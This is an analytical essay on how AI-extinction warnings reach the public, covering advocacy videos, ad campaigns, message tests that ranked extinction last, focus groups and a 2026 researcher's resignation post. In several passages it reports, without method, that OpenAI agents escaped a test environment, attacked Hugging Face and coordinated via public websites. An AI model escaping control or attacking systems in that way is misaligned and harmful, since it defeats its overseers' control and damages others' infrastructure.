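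Such numbers have helped to justify new projects. In *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, Mox, an events and work space in San Francisco, proposed paying twenty people to make videos full-time for three months. It argued that each dollar would buy about 120 minutes of viewing.

None of this measures persuasion. Percy, another commenter, pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or behaved differently, and suggested calling the result a cost per view. People who choose a video about AI risk may already agree with it. Others may watch to the end and remain unconvinced, or accept its argument and do nothing, like most of the voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely. Even at the Harvard book talk, most people's estimates of the danger did not change.

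Spartz's new title brought in millions of extra viewing minutes at almost no cost, which made the video look far more cost-effective even though its argument was presumably the same. To learn whether the video persuaded anybody, a sponsor would have to show it to a random half of a group and survey the whole group some weeks later.

### Advertisements with farmers and carpenters

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, reported it as an $8 million blitz, but the institute's own announcement (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*) said only that it "could spend up to $8 million". Abramovitch and Chen's calculation also puts the price of one Super Bowl advertisement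 at $8 million.

The advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers in their fields, carpenters at work and families at home. The narration says that people have always had tools but that tools "never replaced the people who held them". Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, described both advertisements and reported that the institute was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertising in the state.

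The people in the advertisements are like those the campaign wants to reach, and their concerns are work, family and dignity. In Cardinal & Pine's description, the advertisements do not mention extinction. But Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, warned the outlet of risks "to the human race as a whole" and said there was only "a year or two to get a handle on things". He made a modest request for outside testing before companies release AI systems, as governments already require for new drugs.

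This approach makes it easier to find allies. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, supported the campaign at its launch. A month later Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI companion apps. The institute had also gathered unions, churches and politicians behind its Pro-Human AI Declaration, and it later brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to an assembly in Washington, according to its own account. These allies give the institute access that warnings about extinction probably would not. But DeSantis's order concerns chatbots that harm children, and a company could fix those while continuing to build superintelligence.

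### Humans First and Trump's supporters

Humans First tries to reach a group with particular reason to distrust AI safety nonprofits. It began as a project of the Center for AI Safety. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the center incorporated it in California in January 2026, after months of talks with Joe Allen, a writer who had worked on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives its history in detail.

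The group launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer. Kremer is a former organiser of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and helped to arrange the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended her for her ability to draw large crowds of ordinary people. Transformer points out that her record also makes her loyalty to Trump hard to question.

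Humans First was nonpartisan for about a month. In April it became a purely conservative group led by Kremer, and its left wing began to form a separate organisation. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right use different language and work in completely different ways. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left the group.

Neither Allen nor Kremer is mainly worried about extinction. Allen has never believed AI will lead to collective ruin, and thinks such warnings are exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on. Kremer became involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. In the summer the group turned to protests against data centres, a cause ControlAI stays out of.

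In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the government vet and approve potentially dangerous models before release, which is close to what safety nonprofits want. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was already weighing stricter rules, so the letter may have contributed little to any change in policy. By August Humans First said it represented Trump's base, but a source told Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all".

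### The astroturfing charge

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting an organised, well-funded campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. His article in The Dossier was titled *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and whose donors have funded much of AI safety. Schachtel wrote that Humans First's founders had not publicised their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

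David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the article while about 75 people were attending a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. His post sharing the attack drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

Sacks had made a broader version of the charge in November 2025, when he said that "propaganda money" from effective altruists had turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But China and the United States differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what effect the donors had.

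Jeremy Ornstein, a Humans First organiser, confirmed to NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money, which it would repay from donations. The center denied acting for effective altruism and wrote that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, the better. Allen said nobody had recruited him as a stooge. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years and that Humans First had taken none from him.

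Schachtel was right about where Humans First came from, but his claim that the whole movement is fake is weaker. Transformer visited a protest in New Jersey in July and found more than 30 people of varied politics standing in smoke and heavy rain because they did not want a data centre nearby. But most of them knew little about Humans First beyond its name, so their anger is poor evidence that the group has its own following. The group's conservative rebrand didn't end the suspicion. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused it of using a leftist network to organise its protests.

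### What each side discloses

The loan remains the most awkward point. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid it, but would not say how large it was. The group did not answer a question about other funders. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which it disclosed in the article.

American law does not require a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the legal form of ControlAI's American arm, to name its donors. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants AI companies to be more transparent, gave at least $5.5 million to super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) without revealing where the money came from. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the group for this.

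Groups allied with the AI industry also pay influencers, often with less disclosure. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarised a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to technology investors. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship. Model Republic, which belongs to a watchdog critical of AI companies, inferred many of the payments from patterns in the posts.

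## Message tests that ranked extinction last

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation and two partners tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act. The partners were Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that had consulted the *AI 2027* team. Extinction ranked last of six themes. Five months later Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a larger trial in which extinction also ranked last.

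Because of how these tests worked, they support a narrower conclusion than the claim that the extinction warning has failed with the public. Both campaigners and their opponents have since quoted the results as evidence for that broader claim.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe the American test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wanted to know what would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October, 1,063 people each answered 15 online questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and people picked the most and least compelling.

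This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Researchers use it because people tend to give most messages high marks when they rate them one at a time, while making them choose among messages shows which ones they rank higher.

Suppose a question shows one message about layoffs, one about a chatbot and a lonely teenager, one about a bioweapon and one about extinction. A respondent picks the teenager message as most compelling and the extinction message as least. Those two choices rank five of the six pairs of messages. The teenager message ranks above the other three, and the extinction message also ranks below the layoffs and bioweapon messages. The choices don't show how the respondent ranks the layoffs message against the bioweapon message.

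Respondents saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in total, so each of the 18 came up about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A message with 600 "most" choices and 1,100 "least" choices out of 3,500 would score about −0.14. If everybody chose at random, each message would be chosen as most compelling about a quarter of the times it appeared and as least compelling about a quarter of the time, so it would score about zero.

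Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

The abstract goes further, calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The detailed results are less uniform.

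| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over | Strongest response to children and jobs |
| People without children | Ranked children second |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Most receptive to weapons of mass destruction |

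For most other groups, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme. A campaigner who makes videos for students might reasonably draw a different lesson from these results than one who writes to pensioners.

### What a ranking leaves out

Every question in a MaxDiff survey produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all the messages average about zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero and others above it, whether all 18 would get people to sign a petition or none would.

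Suppose 3% of people sign a petition without seeing a message, 9% sign after a message about extinction and 12% after a message about jobs. MaxDiff would rank extinction below jobs, and it would give the same order if the extinction message had persuaded nobody. Even though both messages work in this example, a campaign that wants only signatures and can buy only one advertisement should choose jobs. But the ranking would not show that talking about extinction is useless, let alone harmful.

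Themes that rank far apart in a forced choice can get similar support when people judge them separately. In the Future of Life Institute's poll on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73% of likely voters supported protecting children and 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence. People can support a policy without finding a message about it compelling, but the small gap suggests that extinction did not rank last because people oppose efforts to prevent it.

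Respondents in the American test were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly, and nobody gave them a petition to sign.

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that the theme's average rose to zero when Trippenbach and colleagues left it out. They concluded that a message's theme matters more than its wording. That may be right, but the mental health result shows that one message can change a theme's average a lot. The researchers acknowledge that they compared only a small part of the range of possible messages.

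The lead researcher works for the Seismic Foundation, whose own surveys had already found that people worried most about jobs and relationships, so the result suits the foundation's approach. This is no reason to doubt the numbers, because CFG and Blue State also took part and the method is standard. Still, it would be reassuring to see the same result from someone who expected the extinction message to win.

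### The British trial

Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial was a randomised experiment with 3,467 British adults, and the group preregistered its plan before collecting data. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who had recently become interested in AI safety, helped bring the trial to campaigners' attention.

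By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is a better measure of support than a stated preference, although signing takes little effort for someone already answering questions on a screen.

The strongest harm scored exactly 100, so the researchers probably set the scale by it. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, and its meaning depends on what zero stands for. If zero is the response of people who read about no harm, the extinction text did move people, though only about a seventh as much as the environmental one. If zero is just the bottom of a stretched scale, the 86-point gap could correspond to a difference of a few percentage points in signatures. The essay gives the scores without the underlying percentages.

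In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the lab planned to split participants among eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The proposal does not mention a control group. Without one, the petition total cannot show how many people would have signed anyway. If the final trial kept eight groups of equal size, each had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter signing, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about six percentage points, so the trial could detect a large advantage for one harm over another but not a small one.

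The two tests differ on much of the order. Jobs won in the United States but reached only 58 in Britain. Environmental harm won in Britain but was not among the American themes. Children's safety came second in the American test, while the nearest British category, relationship harms, did fairly badly. The news may explain some of this, because the essay reports that anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments in the week when a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. These differences make the agreement on last place more impressive, as does the fact that the two groups used different methods in different countries.

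Neither test shows whether an extinction message is better than silence. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and the Harvard talk suggest that it can be, at least for changing beliefs. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot is weak evidence for the same conclusion. People also sometimes act on the warning, as ControlAI's supporters did when they wrote to their representatives, though most of them had probably agreed with ControlAI before it asked them to write.

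### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, each based on research from other fields. They say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and by minimising or rejecting the information. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets attention and then puts most people off. Campaigners would find this hard to notice because they are the unusual people whom the warning did move.

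The evidence for the theory is weaker than it used to be, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of its classic results. The theory also doesn't fit the ranking especially well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably reminded people of death too, yet they did better than messages about extinction. And people in Seismic's focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, rather than avoiding the subject of death. Fear of death may well play some part, but it cannot explain the whole ranking.

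The second explanation is that people have poor intuition for exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to give one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard and twice as many for each square after it, without realising that the 64th square alone will require more than nine quintillion grains. Experiments have confirmed the bias, even among educated people who know about it. Someone who expects AI to improve in a straight line will find a scenario like *AI 2027* unrealistic.

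Todd found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated recent AI progress, which is some indirect evidence of this bias. But the bias mainly explains why people might expect superintelligence to arrive late. It doesn't explain the voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely and still didn't make AI a priority. It also doesn't explain why messages about jobs ranked first, since predictions of mass unemployment assume rapid progress too.

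The third explanation is a lack of personal reference. People remember information better, and engage with it more, when they can connect it to their own lives. They know what it is like to lose a job or worry about a child. Extinction would affect every respondent personally, but nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. Of the three explanations, this one fits the ranking best, though not perfectly, because people without children ranked the message about children second.

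*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, looks like a counterexample because it moved public opinion on a danger its viewers had never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

They also point to Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out but stayed very low, and the Bletchley Park summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, produced a surge in searches for both "AI suicide" and "AI regulation". People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), and one boy's death comes to mind much more easily than a loss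 of control over AI. Search data are volatile, though, as the researchers say, and a week of searching doesn't amount to a political movement.

A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction unlikely or see nothing they could do about it. *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that the British public considered lost privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs both worrying and likely. Bioweapons and AI's role in nuclear control frightened people but felt more distant. The report also had people rate five policy messages moment by moment, and the best ones named somebody responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. An extinction message can include all three by naming the companies, describing what could happen and asking for a ban. The failure of an abstract warning about humanity's future, which includes none of them,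 would be little evidence of how that more specific message would perform.

### When a real incident replaced the experts

If messages about extinction test badly because nobody has experienced anything like it, a real incident should help. Engagious, an American research firm, found some evidence of this almost by accident. It held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script.

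The July script supported its claim about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

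The executives' failure matters to more than one campaign, because ControlAI relies on the names of AI company heads in its supporter guide and its briefings. Those names may impress British politicians but put off American conservatives who think the executives are selling something.

Engagious recommends starting with present problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy), then moving to the Hugging Face attack, then to future catastrophes, with AI as a threat in itself last among them, and finally to specific rules. Its researchers had expected to need the present problems, but not a real example to make the later dangers plausible.

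The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover look like a job for superheroes. In these groups, however, the films seem to have given people a familiar starting point for discussing the subject.

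Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also changed several parts of the script at once, so the share of the effect due to the attack is unknown too. Still, the finding matters for the American ranking, because Seismic's respondents chose among its 18 messages nine months before the attack, and what people find believable can change in a week.

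### Would present harms lead to the right laws?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep extinction in mind, but they want people to mobilise over jobs and children because they believe the resulting pressure could produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy combined into a lasting political agenda. They stress that this is an analogy, not a prediction, and that campaigners would have to connect the issues deliberately.

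Their plan depends on which laws the pressure produces. The table compares what each measure could do, including the ones they hope for and one they fear legislators would settle for.

| Measure | Against present harms | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Could catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Too late for a system that gets out while the company is still developing it |
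| Independent audits | Check what a company says about protecting users | Useful if auditors can inspect unreleased systems |
| Legal liability | Lets families sue and gives companies a reason to take care | May deter smaller accidents, but after extinction there is nobody left to sue |
| Transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers | Expose harms that a company has hidden | Could bring out early signs of danger |
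| Age limits on chatbots | Protect children | No obvious effect |

Some of these would help with both, particularly audits and whistleblower protection. But a legislator responding to parents has little reason to extend audits to systems that no child can use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came out of an internal test, which a law on released products might not have covered.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a British precedent. After the death of the teenager Molly Russell, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Public attention moved from bad content to the design of the platforms, and the resulting Online Safety Act went far beyond the case that had inspired it. Ministers have kept adding to the Act, which now covers AI chatbots, but all the additions concern what people see and do online. The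 example gives no evidence that a child-safety law would grow into controls on superintelligence without somebody making a separate case for them.

A less encouraging precedent is the campaigns that won bans on facial recognition in US cities such as San Francisco. Social Change Lab's article *Where is the AI safety movement?* (NationofChange, 2025) calls such moments "disparate and localized". They dealt with specific harms rather than the larger risks.

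Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, doubts that a movement could change course later. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that people commit themselves to vague ideas and specific asks, then judge their movement by its progress on those asks. A change of goal can feel like betrayal and lead to splits. If he is right, people who joined to save their jobs will not readily accept that the real issue was superintelligence. PauseAI's failure to interest artists who opposed generative AI is consistent with this. But Leicht also thinks that neither the ideas nor the policy demands of AI safety can hold a wide audience, and he takes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an early sign of how public engagement will go.

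Another danger is that outsiders take over the movement. A contribution to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, on LessWrong, warns that they can redirect the political will behind broad opposition to AI. Its example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government set up to protect the public from the railroads and which the railroads may later have used to suppress competition. The contributor is criticizing people who openly ask for a treaty against superintelligence, so the criticism applies at least as strongly to a movement that asks for something else first.

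The July focus groups provide the best evidence on the other side. Participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. A voter who cares only about jobs might therefore accept rules that would help against loss of control, so campaigners may not have to persuade everybody about extinction. They would have to propose the right rules themselves, though, because few parents will ask for incident reports unprompted. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

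People with different worries can form alliances, as Food & Water Watch's support for the Sanders and Casar bill showed. But those allies joined after the bill's purpose had been stated openly, whereas the present-harms strategy relies on gaining allies first and stating the purpose later.

All of this assumes that public pressure affects policy. *Messages, frames and messengers*, by a communications specialist from the climate movement, notes that political scientists disagree about this. Gilens and Page found that economic elites dominate American policy, while Burstein's review found that public opinion matters, and more so when an issue becomes salient. *Messages, frames and messengers* also reports that social movements typically shift opinion by between a few percentage points and the low teens, and have weaker effects on law.

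Some of AI safety's clearest successes came from talking to officials rather than the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's executive order and the British institute that tests AI models. The next president revoked the order, which is an argument for also building support among voters.

### Three hundred marchers and one petition

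Supporters of leading with present harms often compare how many people each cause mobilises. In February 2026 PauseAI helped organise a march past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. About 300 people came, a record for a protest solely about AI's risks. Around the same time, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. More than 800 American community groups were fighting data centres, and their opposition had stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025.

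The comparison between the march and the Pennsylvania petition is weaker than it looks, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching through London takes most of a Saturday. Comparing the petition with ControlAI's 195,000 messages to politicians would make extinction look far more popular, but it would be no fairer. The size of the march is also disputed, since a volunteer who took part wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that she had walked with "thousands" of others.

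The march was only partly about extinction. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups were there in equal numbers. By the organisers' count, present harms therefore drew about 150 people, no more than extinction did. It seems to be as hard to draw a crowd with a general complaint about AI's present harms as with one about its future.

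Data centres differ from both in more than timing. A resident knows where the building will stand, what it may do to the electricity bill and which council will vote on it, and a few hundred neighbours can win. The essay describes the harms that move people as "specific, local, fightable and immediate", and extinction has none of these qualities. But bias in hiring software is immediate but not local, and a worker may see no way to fight a layoff. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

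Opposition to data centres may also do little to reduce the risk of extinction. It could slow AI down if it made computing power scarce, but a company that loses one site can look for another. And a council worried about water has no view on what the computers are for. This supports ControlAI's decision to stay out of these disputes.

### Is it honest?

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of extinction, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely hold those fears, even though he deeply disagrees with them. But he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He had read about the British trial and predicted many arguments about warfare and the environment.

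His criticism would be unfair to somebody who worries about both children and extinction and mentions children first. Everyone who speaks to an audience chooses an order, and there is nothing sinister in the Center for AI Safety's advice to begin with what people already care about. It is a problem when a campaigner takes up an issue only because it tested well. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this when they write that the idea of a child's suicide "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They clearly take such deaths seriously and want laws that would prevent more of them, but a bereaved parent might be upset to read that sentence in a paper about how to mobilise people against a different danger.

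Choosing messages by their effect also tempts people to exaggerate. The polling firm Blue Rose Research showed respondents a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure had no credible empirical basis. ITIF isn't neutral, since it generally opposes heavy regulation and dismisses superintelligence as science fiction. Its objection is still useful, because campaigns can exaggerate present harms as easily as future ones. People can check a five-year forecast about jobs, and a campaign that gets it wrong may lose their trust before it mentions extinction.

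MIRI would add that audiences notice when somebody is managing them. In this case they can find out, because Seismic and its partners published their strategy, and Ng's readers have now heard about the British results from an opponent. Publishing the strategy counts in the researchers' favour, since people who wanted to deceive the public would have kept it quiet. But it also means a campaigner who opens with jobs should be ready to be asked what they are really worried about.

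The order that Engagious recommends gives them an answer, because extinction comes up in the same conversation. A listener who hears about jobs, then Hugging Face, then the possibility that AI threatens everybody can decide how much to believe. Someone who sees only the Future of Life Institute's advertisements with farmers and carpenters can't do that, and may be surprised to learn later that the people who paid for the advertisements fear human extinction.

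## A resignation in September 2026 and the polls around it

The most widely seen warning about extinction so far is probably a resignation post whose theme had ranked last in the message tests. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days.

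### What Coxon and his colleagues claimed

Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, whereas most of the prominent researchers who had left AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He cited AI's recent results in mathematics and the July attack on Hugging Face. He said many colleagues agreed with him about the risk but had accepted that the race would go on and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

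He expected people to call the post a marketing stunt and denied in advance that it was one. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Dan Hendrycks had described a similar gap between what people say in public and in private when he organised the 2023 statement.

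Several people still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

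The replies confirm Coxon's main claim about what people in the industry believe. They are weaker evidence that extinction is likely, because Hubinger gave a number without the reasoning behind it. The dates also differ. "By the end of the decade" leaves about four years, while Hubinger's estimate runs until 2036, so someone could accept his 10% and still think extinction by 2030 is very unlikely.

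### Earlier warnings from inside the companies

Other researchers had left AI companies with public warnings since 2023, and some were much better known than Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared how widely their messages spread. The table adds a later count for Coxon from *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

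| Who left | Date | Employer | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Google | General AI may be much closer than he had thought | Warned in a newspaper interview |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
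| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone within the decade | Over 150 million in about two days |

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left in May 2024 after disputes over safety. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw that month's departures as company drama, because the board had briefly removed Sam Altman the previous November.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei and other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist. Judged by seniority alone, their warning carried more weight than the resignation of someone who had been at Anthropic for four months.

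Views are a rough measure of reach. X can count one person several times, and someone counted as a view may not have read the whole post. Lichtenberg at one point wrongly treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts. But Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's over roughly the same length of time, and no plausible counting error would explain that difference.

### Congress, the president and the chief executives

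American lawmakers responded within two days. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff, and that it included members who rarely say much about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, among them Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman asking about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate with each other.

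Fewer Republicans joined in, but Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". His committee oversees the department that includes the government's AI safety researchers. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. In 2023, by contrast, one member of Congress, Ted Lieu, signed the extinction statement, and White House officials answered questions about it without promising anything new.

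The resignation's effect on legislation is harder to judge. Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The resignation can't have started this work, because Thune told Reuters in late July that he had already spent "quite a while" on the legislation. But it may have made the bill more urgent. According to IAPP, people familiar with the negotiations told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

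Some of the political responses Lichtenberg lists were already under way when Coxon resigned. Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to pause AI five days earlier, and a Labour MP's bill to ban superintelligence reached the Commons on the day of the resignation.

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He was worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. Three days later, on a visit to Ireland, he blamed "negative" forces for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (AFP, 2026). He also said AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon rejected the warning too (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon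 Valley*, 2026). The European Commission, however, called for global rules before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping later that month.

The heads of the AI companies agreed more with the warning than with the president. OpenAI said on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. On 12 September Amodei urged companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing safety.

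AFP wrote that Coxon's post had prompted Amodei's appeal. The post probably affected the timing, but Anthropic had already called in June for companies to slow or suspend development, and Altman had said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Coxon got them to repeat these views to a larger audience during heavy news coverage.

### Why this post spread

One suggested reason is that Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before any of them would have vested, so he could say that he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of preaching while getting rich. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which someone trying to raise its share price would be unlikely to do.

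Giving up his shares may have helped his credibility, but it cannot explain how the post took off, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* presented the detail as a scoop. The sacrifice was also not new, since ControlAI had been telling British lawmakers for over a year about employees who gave up shares worth millions to speak out.

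Support from colleagues is a better explanation because it came quickly and from people who still worked at the company. A reader who suspected Coxon was a disgruntled employee could see the head of alignment science publicly agreeing with him. The July letter had many more signatures, but it asked for pacing tools, whereas Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans.

The wording probably mattered too. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes is about OpenAI's safety culture and doesn't mention death. Sharma warned of a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Coxon said who might die, what would kill them and when. This somewhat supports MIRI's view that people listen to a blunt warning. But bluntness was not enough on its own in March 2023, when people in the White House briefing room laughed at a MIRI researcher's prediction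 that everyone on Earth would die.

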